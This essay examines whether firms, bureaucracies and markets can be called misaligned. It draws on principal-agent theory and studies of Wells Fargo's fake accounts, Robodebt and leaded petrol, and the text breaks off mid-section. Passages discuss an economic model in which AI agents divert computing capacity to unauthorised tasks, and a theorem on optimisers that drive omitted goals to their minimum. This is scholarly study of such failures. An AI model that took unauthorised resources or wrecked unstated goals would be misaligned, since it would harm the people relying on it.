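# Misaligned Institutions and the Priorities of AI Alignment Research

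## What does it mean to call an institution misaligned?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend or value. A navigation app fails at this in a small, everyday way when it minimises distance and sends a driver who wants to get home onto a flooded road. Much of the field grew out of concern about far more capable systems, up to superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the abilities of any human or human group in nearly every domain.

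Some writers call a firm, bureaucracy or market misaligned when its incentives and rules persistently produce results that conflict with what the people it affects value. For example, a factory may keep polluting a river although most of the people who work there, buy its goods or live downstream wish it would stop. These writers see institutional misalignment as a form of the alignment problem that societies already live with, and some of them conclude that alignment researchers should work on it. Others think the comparison is misleading and draws effort away from AI. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part is about terms that come from sociology, economics and computer science and have slightly different meanings in each field.

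### Institutions, principals and agents

Sociologists use "institution" to mean a lasting arrangement of roles and rules that coordinates many people, such as a hospital, a government agency or a business corporation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* stresses that the roles depend on one another. In a hospital, the surgeon cannot begin until the anaesthetist has done her part, and the hospital carries on after both have retired. Some institutions are systems of organisations, so a market can count as an institution too.

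Economists often use "institution" in a narrower sense. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), which applies institutional economics to the inner parts of AI systems, adopts Douglass North's definition of institutions as humanly devised constraints: laws, property rights, customs and the means of enforcing them. On this account, a property right makes theft less worthwhile than trade without making the thief any less greedy. In North's usage, the company law that an oil company operates under is an institution, but the company itself is not. People who call an oil company misaligned are usually talking about both the company and the law.

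Whether an institution can have goals of its own is disputed. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call anything an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, which includes firms and governments as well as people and robots. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit go further and argue that some group reasoning does not reduce to the reasoning of the members. A standard example is a university committee of three deciding whether to give a candidate a permanent post based on teaching, research and administration. Each member finds the candidate excellent in a different two of these areas. If the members vote once, on whether the candidate excels in all three, they refuse unanimously. If they vote on each criterion separately, the candidate wins every vote two to one and gets the post. Critics reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that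 all the reasoning still happens in the three members' heads. Even if the critics are right, it still makes sense to talk about misaligned institutions. The same three people with the same opinions produce opposite outcomes under different rules, so one can ask what the rules bring about without first deciding whether the committee has a mind.

Alignment researchers also use "agent" in a sense borrowed from economics. A principal delegates a task, and an agent carries it out but may have other aims or better information. A home owner who hires an estate agent is a principal. Under the usual American commission of the early 2000s, the seller's agent personally kept about 1.5 per cent of the price. If one more week on the market would add $11,100 to the price of a $300,000 house, the owner would gain $10,434 by waiting and the agent $167, so the agent would have a reason to recommend the quick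 sale. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson looked for this effect in 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes. According to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005), a digest of their study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the agents' own homes stayed on the market almost ten days longer and sold for about 3.7 per cent more than comparable ones.

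That may not be exploitation, although it looks like it. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, found a similar premium of 3 to 4 per cent in Phoenix and Atlanta. When they added the text of the listings, which describes things like a house's condition and quality, to their model, the premium fell to 1.7 per cent in Phoenix and lost statistical significance in Atlanta. It seems that agents tend to own nicer houses. The gap in incentives can be calculated, but the harm it does is uncertain. For institutions in general, too, a bad incentive is a reason to look for harm, but it does not establish how much, if any, has been done.

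In economics the agent already has goals and the principal looks for incentives to influence its behaviour, whereas in AI alignment the principal has to supply the goals. Korinek and Balwit think this difference is less fundamental than it looks, since parents and military leaders also try to instil goals, and programmers often have to work around software that they cannot rewrite. Some economists now model AI as they would an employee. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, supposes that firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. In this model, diversion makes the remaining useful capacity more valuable, so prices discourage it, but this effect weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss common to everyone.

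### Proxies and externalities

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, as exam results are for education. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines are under pressure to raise it. When the standing of English schools depended on how many pupils reached a grade C at sixteen, teachers had a reason to concentrate on pupils at the border between C and D and neglect the rest. Policy debates can also be affected. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) observes that once political pressure centres on test scores, these debates focus on how to raise them, and the aim of producing creative or well-rounded citizens goes unstated.

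An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* gives the example of driving to work, where the low price of fuel leaves out the environmental cost of not taking the train. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes a home owner who lives near a factory smokestack. The factory does not bear the home owner's losses, so production costs it less than it costs society, and it produces more than it would if it had to pay the full cost. Research has benefits for outsiders, but a company that pays for it seldom collects everything that others gain from its discoveries, so companies do too little of it.

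The two ideas describe different problems. A school that drills its pupils for the test is failing at its own goal of educating them, while a factory that pollutes the air may be fully achieving its goal and still harming the people nearby.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit make the same distinction for AI systems. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, which take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Direct alignment can fail because the operator doesn't work out what she wants, because she doesn't convey it to the system, or because the system doesn't turn it into the right actions.

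Two of the paper's examples show the contrast between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The program infers race anyway from names, addresses and schools. Ted did not get what he wanted, so direct alignment failed. Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and does not change course. The system achieved its assigned goal, but social alignment failed. In another version of Mark's example, the polarisation dismays him, and the case becomes a failure of direct alignment. The software is the same in both versions, so classifying the failure requires knowing what the operator wanted as well as what the system does.

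Suppose a parcel company asks an AI planner for the cheapest lawful routes. The planner finds that a quiet residential street saves each van three minutes, and 200 vans a day begin to use it. The company saves ten hours of driving a day, worth £200. The 150 households on the street would each have paid £2 a day to keep their quiet, or £300 in total. The AI has followed its instructions without error or deception, but the town is £100 worse off every day. A more obedient planner would not help, and neither would a human dispatcher with the same instructions. The example therefore also describes a misaligned institution, because the company has to pay for driving time but not for the quiet that residents lose.

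If the households instead valued their quiet at £100 in total, they would suffer the same noise, but by this reckoning the vans should stay. Social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit understand it, requires only that someone weighs externalities, not that they fall to zero. For example, most societies allow a firm to win customers from a rival, even though this hurts the rival.

### Whose values set the standard

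The sums above assumed that a pound counts the same whoever holds it, which is a moral judgment. If the residents are the poorest people in town, someone who judges a society by its worst-off members may want the vans gone even when the total favours keeping them. No neutral formula will settle this disagreement. Majority voting, for example, can produce a circular ranking. If one townsperson ranks the policies for the street as open, toll, closed, another as toll, closed, open, and a third as closed, open, toll, then majorities prefer open to toll, toll to closed, and closed to open. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator.

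Korinek and Balwit respond that even if society has no complete ranking, it has a partial one, made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. The three townspeople, for example, might all prefer any of their policies to letting vans race past the school as children leave. On this view, an AI is misaligned when its choices contradict the partial ranking, and the same test applies naturally to institutions. The test clearly identifies gross harms, but it will often leave unsettled much of what people dispute about companies, such as pay or prices.

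LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, doubts that there is any usable common standard. Take "the values of humanity" as the preferences that all people share, and the set is effectively empty. Take them as justice or welfare, and they are too vague to direct a machine. LaCroix would therefore replace the question of whether a system is aligned with whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Misalignment can arise along three axes:

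- objectives: how well the formal target captures what the principal really wants;
- information: how far people can observe, understand and check what the system does;
- principals: whose interests count, whether those of the people who build, run, regulate or use a system (LaCroix calls them all "shareholders") or those of everyone it affects.

Predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will happen, goes wrong in all of these ways. The software learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have patrolled more than where crime occurs. It therefore rates neighbourhoods with a history of heavy policing as dangerous, so police patrol them more and make more arrests there. The residents bear the consequences but are the least able to get the model corrected.

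LaCroix's argument against a common standard is weaker than he wants because it works best against values that everyone shares, and a standard could require only near-universal agreement. For example, Korinek and Balwit cite the view that humans should stay involved in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons, which is specific enough to act on. But anyone who calls an institution misaligned still has to say with whom, since a cigarette company may be well aligned with its investors for decades but not with its customers.

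People also disagree about what kind of standard institutions should be judged by. On one account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, institutions exist to provide collective goods, so a police force can be judged by whether it protects people. Followers of Louis Althusser and Michel Foucault hold that institutions serve mainly as instruments of power. If they are right, a police force that bullies the poor is doing what it exists to do, and calling it "misaligned" understates the problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" in a less moral sense, for the degree to which a system, whether AI or societal, satisfies what humans want. The paper explicitly makes no claim about whether such systems are ethical or just, so its description of present-day economies and states as "fairly aligned" does not imply moral approval.

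Even AI researchers use "alignment" to mean different things. Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group, lists six problems that researchers call "the alignment problem", among them preventing a takeover by AI agents, making systems reliable at the tasks people set them, and securing good long-term outcomes for society. Anyone who uses one name for all six assumes, without argument, that solving one would solve the rest. Grietzer wants work on institutions and technical safety together, but distrusts the phrase "institutional alignment problem" because it suggests that good institutional design means getting people to carry out a goal fixed in advance. This objection is fair, since a court or a parliament is valuable partly because it lets people go on disagreeing about goals. The phrase does less harm when it means only a gap between results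 and what people value, without implying that a correct goal already exists.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

Writers who compare institutions with AI may be claiming any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that institutions illustrate the AI problem. The estate agent example helps a newcomer see why delegation goes wrong, and the school example helps them see why proxies go wrong. An illustration only has to resemble AI in the respect it is meant to explain, and an invented example would work as well as a real one.

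A bolder claim is that the record of institutions is evidence about AI, so we should expect machines to be about as harmful, or as controllable, as corporations have been. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the blogger Scott Alexander have disagreed about a version of this claim. The inference requires that misalignment in institutions and in AI share causes as well as a name, and the causes may differ in important ways. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because they need human labour and thought. If AI removes that need, institutions' reassuring record is a poor guide to what happens next.

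The remaining claim, about priorities, is that alignment researchers should work on institutions. It does not follow from either of the other two. Someone who finds the parallel exact may still leave company law to lawyers, who know more about it. It is also possible to reject the parallel and want institutional work anyway, because institutions decide what AI gets built and for whom. Edelman and colleagues make a similar argument. They point out that an AI perfectly aligned with the organisation running it can still lead to bad outcomes, and they call for aligning both at once, which they name full-stack alignment. To justify a research agenda, this argument would also have to show that alignment researchers can do something useful about institutions that others are not already doing, and that it is worth more than the work on AI they would give up.

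## How do institutions cause harm that few of their members want?

The case for calling institutions misaligned rests on examples in which a firm, a bureaucracy or a market did serious harm that few of its members intended. Courts and official inquiries have documented two such cases in unusual detail: fake accounts at the American bank Wells Fargo, and unlawful debts under Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. Leaded petrol is a similar case involving a market. In all three cases, some people also misled others or kept quiet, so incentives only partly explain the harm.

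### A sales target at Wells Fargo

In its 2012 statement of values, Wells Fargo promised to start with "what the customer needs—not with what we want to sell them". As evidence that it was doing so, the bank gave investors its cross-sell metric, the number of accounts and products per household. This was a reasonable proxy at first, since a satisfied customer may well bring more business to the same bank. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Wells Fargo, in which the bank admitted the facts and prosecutors agreed to hold off on charges, describes how the metric stopped reflecting whether customers were sold what they needed.

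Leaders of Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, raised the sales plans nearly every year until 2013. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors produced with a law firm, records that people called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked districts against one another. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. But fear seems to have mattered more than the bonuses. Employees who cheated blamed sales pressure more often than anything else, and many believed they could lose their jobs for missing a target.

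By about 2010, people in various parts of the division thought the plans were far too high to meet by selling products customers wanted. Thousands of employees made up the difference by forging signatures, opening credit cards in customers' names and sometimes replacing customers' phone numbers with wrong ones so that the bank's satisfaction surveys would not reach them.

The bank did check the quality of new current and savings accounts by tracking the share into which customers paid more than a token sum. This share fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. From 2010, district managers whose share was under 85 per cent risked losing part of their bonus. Some employees evaded the check by moving a customer's money from a real account into a fake one. The fake accounts also stayed in the totals that leaders used to set the next year's targets, so cheating in one year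 raised the quota for the next.

The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of accounts that customers never authorised at up to 2.1 million. Wells Fargo admitted that it collected millions of dollars in fees and interest it had no right to and damaged some customers' credit ratings.

Senior people at Wells Fargo had plenty of warning. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that cases of manipulated sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Also in 2004, Carrie Tolstedt wrote in an email that a bank which rewards its staff for sales per day alone is "asking for trouble". She later ran the Community Bank under a system much like the one she had described. By 2012 some of her regional executives were regularly objecting to the plans, and when a colleague asked the head of deposit products why she was setting targets that nobody could reach,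 she replied that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". One employee told the chief executive's office in 2013 that the 1991 Gulf War had been less stressful than working for the bank, according to The Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal*.

The chief executive, John Stumpf, learned in 2013 that the bank was firing about 1 per cent of the division's workforce each year for sales violations. He took this as good news because it seemed to mean that the other 99 per cent were honest. But the figure covered only people the bank had caught. In 2015 the division played down both the pressure on staff and the extent of the cheating when it gave information to its main federal regulator. The same year a board committee asked for the total number of firings but received a partial figure of 230. The directors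 learned only in September 2016 that the total since 2011 was about 5,300.

The directors had a stake in this account of what they knew. In *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) complained that their report largely ignored the board's own central role. The bank's later admissions to prosecutors support the main story about targets and pressure, but do not show how much the board should have found out for itself.

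### An averaging rule in Australian welfare

Robodebt was meant to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they reported. The government also wanted to save money, and in 2015 it adopted a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview of what happened next, written by the later Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry.

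Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years. Its staff examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year, speaking to the recipient and, if necessary, the employer before deciding whether the recipient owed anything. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies with as little staff involvement as possible. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy online, software divided the tax office's income figure evenly across the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

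Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half, with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$13,000 and gives the whole year as the period. The software divides this evenly into A$500 for each of 26 fortnights. She now seems to have had A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, so she gets a bill for money she does not owe.

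She could in theory correct the mistake, but the scheme made this hard. The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters, to push people online. It sent some letters to addresses years out of date. The debts could go back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In trials in 2015 only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017 it had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. Many also had to pay a 10 per cent penalty.

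Robodebt went wrong by treating a mismatch between two records as proof of a debt, when it was only a good reason to investigate. Checking each case would have required staff, and the promised savings depended on doing without them.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the settlement he approved lets people claim for psychiatric illness caused by such a death.

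In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", the Law Society Journal reports. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said no legislation was needed, did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

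Officials also weakened the bodies that were supposed to check their work. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the Department of Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging but cited no law. He pressed for the earlier advice, and officials supplied it with an explanation that the Royal Commission found to be untrue. He then reported that the scheme calculated debts accurately, and ministers quoted his report to answer critics. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services corrected the debts in those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. In August 2018 an outside law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was not permissible, but nobody asked the firm to finish the advice or acted on it.

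### Lead in petrol

In 1921, carmakers needed to stop fuel from igniting too early, because early ignition made engines knock, wasted power and caused damage. Sutton recounts in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* how Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that adding a trace of lead to the fuel stopped the knocking. General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont were soon making or selling the additive under the brand name Ethyl.

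People had long known that lead was poisonous, but the price of leaded fuel did not include the harm from its exhaust. Suppose a town has 1,000 drivers, and leaded fuel saves each of them 10 cents a tank but does $1 of harm per tank, spread evenly over all 1,000. A driver who buys it saves 10 cents and suffers only a tenth of a cent of harm from her own exhaust. When everyone buys it, each driver saves 10 cents and suffers $1 of harm. They would all be better off if nobody used leaded fuel, but a driver who gives it up alone loses almost 10 cents, so the externality persists even if every driver understands it.

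Real buyers did not understand it perfectly, and the companies were partly to blame. In 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant became so violently ill that colleagues had to wrestle them into straitjackets. Six died, and The Conversation reports 11 more deaths around the same time at General Motors and DuPont plants. A Standard Oil spokesman told reporters that "Nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest." In 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned of a slower danger to everyone else. He estimated that 30 tons of lead a year would fall on New York's Fifth Avenue, according to Scroll.in. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes his prediction that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that people would hardly notice the poisoning.

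The US Public Health Service held a hearing on the issue that May, and both the companies and their critics appeared. Some cities and states had banned the fuel, but the country adopted it anyway. According to a history on the website Environmental History, people later forgot these bans so thoroughly that they thought a much later ordinance was the first of its kind. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's chief medical consultant from 1925 to 1958, kept defending the fuel after he retired.

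It is hard to say how avoidable all this was. Henderson and other critics insisted that safer additives existed, but did not say which. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, a study of the company's archives, notes that nobody resolved the dispute and that historians had not explored it, mainly because the archives were incomplete. The companies' choice looks much worse if the alternatives were good, and the case is closer to a pure externality if they were poor.

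### How the harm ended

| | Wells Fargo | Robodebt | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Sell customers what they need | Recover overpaid benefits | Stop engines knocking |
| Incentive | Ever more products per household | Budget savings with few staff | A useful additive whose price left out the harm to health |
| Mechanism | A proxy pushed too hard | A rule applied without checking individual cases | An externality |
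| Recorded harm | Millions of unauthorised accounts | 433,000 people, A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts | 17 workers dead around 1924, and lead in the air of whole countries |
| Early warning | 2002 | 2014 | 1924–25 |
| End | 2016 | 2019 | From the 1970s to 2021 |
| What ended it | Newspaper reports, a city's lawsuit, regulators | Cases in the Federal Court | Health research, pollution laws, national bans |

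The bank and the two Australian departments delayed even though people in them had been warned. Acting on the warnings would have meant giving up something those people badly wanted, so they explained the warnings away. The institutions changed course when outsiders could force them to.

At Wells Fargo, the outsiders were reporters at the Los Angeles Times, who described the cheating in 2013, and the Los Angeles City Attorney, who sued in May 2015. The bank settled with the city and two federal regulators for $185 million on 8 September 2016. Five days later, it announced that it would end its product sales goals. It eventually paid $3 billion to resolve the federal criminal and civil investigations.

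Publicity alone did not stop Robodebt. At Christmas 2016, newspapers were full of stories about false debts, and the national body for welfare charities wrote to the minister explaining what averaging did. The government attacked its critics in the media and continued the scheme for almost three more years. In 2019, two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first one's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. That November, the second case and advice from the government's own Solicitor-General brought an end to debts based only on averaging. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a class action in 2021. It will pay up to A$548.5 million more under a further settlement that Beach approved in June 2026. The Australian broadcaster SBS puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion,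 more than the whole package was supposed to save.

Before these court cases, Robodebt's victims could win one at a time without changing the rule that had harmed them. Similarly, Wells Fargo's personnel staff, lawyers and auditors handled complaints and lawsuits one by one and rarely asked what they had in common. So an institution can have a working complaints system and still keep causing the harm people complain about. Several of the 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) address this by calling for publishing important tribunal rulings, attaching legal advice to proposals that go to Cabinet, and giving departments a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The Australian Government counts 56 recommendations and says it has accepted all of them at least in principle, though this does not mean it has carried them out.

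No single lawsuit could have corrected the price of petrol. Type Investigations describes how better instruments gradually let scientists measure the damage from lead more exactly. Governments then had to act for everyone at once. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s. It helped that lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet pollution limits. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

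These cases became well known because somebody eventually exposed and stopped them. They say little about how often such harms go uncorrected.

### Is "misaligned" the right word?

Wells Fargo admitted that employees had stolen identities and falsified records, and its directors blamed "misaligned compensation incentives". This was fraud, but employees' dishonesty probably wasn't the whole explanation, because replacing them didn't stop it. The bank fired thousands, and at least 30 per cent of the division's staff left each year from 2011 to 2015, yet new people went on doing the same things. Reported allegations rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 as sales targets became harder to meet, and fell after the bank eased them. This suggests that the targets were a major cause, although the bank also tightened its controls at about the same time, which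 may explain part of the fall. Managers also mattered, since California and Arizona had far more suspect accounts per employee than other states under the same national system.

Bad law explains the harm from leaded petrol fairly well, because governments allowed companies to sell a poison without paying for the damage. Calling the market misaligned adds little to that explanation. Bad law doesn't explain Robodebt well, because the law required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income and they didn't follow it.

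Indifference fits Robodebt better. The Royal Commission saw at best obliviousness, and at worst "a callous disregard", towards people who could not manage an online system. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why so many officials were indifferent at once. Part of the answer is that officials had reason not to ask whether the debts were real, because that also meant asking whether the promised savings were real. The word "misaligned" is useful here because it directs attention to what the institution rewarded, which would have to change before different people could do better.

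Calling these institutions misaligned also makes it easy to exaggerate how unwanted the harm was. Few people wanted the harm itself, but some wanted what caused it and accepted the harm that followed. Senior leaders in Wells Fargo's Community Bank did not ask for forged signatures, but until about 2015 they regarded bad sales as "merely the cost of doing business". Robodebt suited a minister, Scott Morrison, who had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Leaded petrol made money for its producers.

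Responsibility is also hard to assign. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known that Robodebt was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of new documents. With these available, Beach thought there was a serious case for misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to know that an act is unlawful or be recklessly indifferent to whether it is. He thought the case was especially strong from 2017 onwards, but the settlement meant no court had to decide it.

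In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, a senior official in the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues in the Department of Social Services while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet proposal. The other, a deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, as set out in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament. A description of Robodebt that mentions only savings targets and averaging rules would leave out these deliberate deceptions.

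The same anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question. The anti-corruption commission instead attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

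The explanation people accept affects who is held responsible. Almost all the Wells Fargo employees who lost their jobs over the cheating worked in branches, although the directors also dismissed five senior executives and cut or took back more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that the anti-corruption commission decided not to refer the two Robodebt officials for criminal charges. The article quotes a Melbourne woman who called the decision "grossly disappointing". The government had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning.

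## Does one theory explain both institutional and AI failures?

The sales targets at Wells Fargo look much like a badly specified goal for an AI system. The resemblance would be more useful if one theory explained both, because a remedy that worked for banks might then work for AI systems. The obvious candidate is principal-agent theory from economics, which some AI researchers have adapted to AI.

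### Paying for half of a job

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) presents a model of when the opponents are right.

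In the model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. She receives a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured output. She likes her job enough to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus. An hour on one task tires her as much as an hour on any other.

Suppose a teacher works ten hours and splits them between measured work, *m*, and unmeasured work, *u*. Both are essential, so the value of her teaching is *m* times *u*. On a fixed wage she has no reason to favour either, and if the school asks for an even split, her teaching is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If the school then adds a bonus for *m*, she spends nine hours on measured work and one on unmeasured work. The measure rises from 5 to 9, so a head teacher who looked only at the measure would think she had improved by 80 per cent, but the value of her teaching has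 fallen from 25 to 9.

This example is milder than the model, only because the teacher cares about unmeasured work for its own sake and so keeps one hour for it. In the model, an hour of unmeasured work takes the employee as much effort as an hour of measured work and earns her nothing extra, so even a tiny bonus moves all ten hours to *m*, and the value falls to zero. Holmström and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this type has no bonus at all.

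In a more general version the tasks need not compete so directly. For an employee who does not mind risk, the best bonus for measured work is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the employee's costs of effort, is how much unmeasured work she drops for each extra unit of measured work. For example, an hour of test preparation might be worth £10 to a school and an hour of other teaching £15. If a teacher drops half an hour of other teaching for each extra hour of test preparation, the bonus should be £2.50 an hour. If she drops a full hour, the formula gives minus £5, and the school should discourage test preparation. If extra test preparation leads her to do more of the other teaching, the bonus should exceed £10.

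Some evidence from business fits the model. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's let franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, but typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee will protect the restaurant's future returns because they belong to the franchisee, while a manager with a large sales bonus might let the place run down. Studies of electronics companies also found that how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. Other theories could explain either pattern, but the model also explains why so many jobs pay a flat wage.

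Employers can also redesign the work. In the model, they do best to give the easily measured tasks to one employee, with a strong bonus, and the rest to another. This fails when the tasks cannot be separated, as with speed and care in making a single object. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a similar shift in his own thinking, from pay alone towards the many other instruments that firms use.

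### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying an AI's reward as closely related to the problem that Holmström and Milgrom studied. The link is clearest in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which examines when it is harmful to optimise for only part of what someone wants.

In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually she can have more of one only by giving up some of another. She gives a machine an objective that includes *J* of the features, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the machine increases this objective as far as it can.

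Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The site gets a score for each, and its true value is the sum of the four scores. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the machine to maximise only revenue and engagement.

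Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the machine shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the site might reach 5, 5, 5 and 5. That total of 20 is the best possible, and a designer who checked at this point would see a success. But the machine keeps going and finishes at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14, which is worse than the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible level, because as long as any of that feature remained, the machine could give up a little more of it to gain something in the objective. This need not be a disaster, and on the website the loss is two points.

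According to their main theorem, the loss has no limit when two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Mathematically, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact (closed and bounded). Diminishing returns can produce this, as when each further gain in revenue adds less and displaces more. The second condition is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. When both hold, optimising any fixed objective that leaves something out will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level.

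So setting a minimum level for the omitted features would limit the damage. The theorem concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm occurs. It covers a single person whose preferences are known. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining many people's preferences to later work, so their result applies much more to direct alignment than to social alignment.

The website and the school fail for the same reason. Each has a scarce resource, a measure that captures only part of the goal, and something that shifts the resource towards what is measured. But the remedies differ, because a teacher will still work and follow instructions if the school drops the bonus, while the machine in this model does nothing useful without an objective.

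Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies. One is to make the machine hold every omitted feature constant, so that any rise in its objective is a true gain. But people may not know what all those features are. The other is to replace the objective at regular intervals. This doesn't help against the worst possible machine, which would wreck an omitted feature for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch that machine off immediately. But if the machine sacrifices omitted features only as far as its objective requires, each new objective can name the features the person would currently gain most from improving. In the website example, these are revenue and engagement at first. Once all four features are at 5, they matter equally and she should stop.

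Updating works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for her to react and she can still change its objective. If the assumptions behind both remedies hold, using them together leads to the best possible state. Managers could also revise a proxy as conditions change. Wells Fargo did close to the opposite when it kept the same proxy and raised the target nearly every year.

### What people leave unsaid

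Writing down the full objective at the start seldom works. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* by comparing rewards with contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall far short because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive and courts cannot verify some facts. The parties may also prefer to settle some points later, when they know more.

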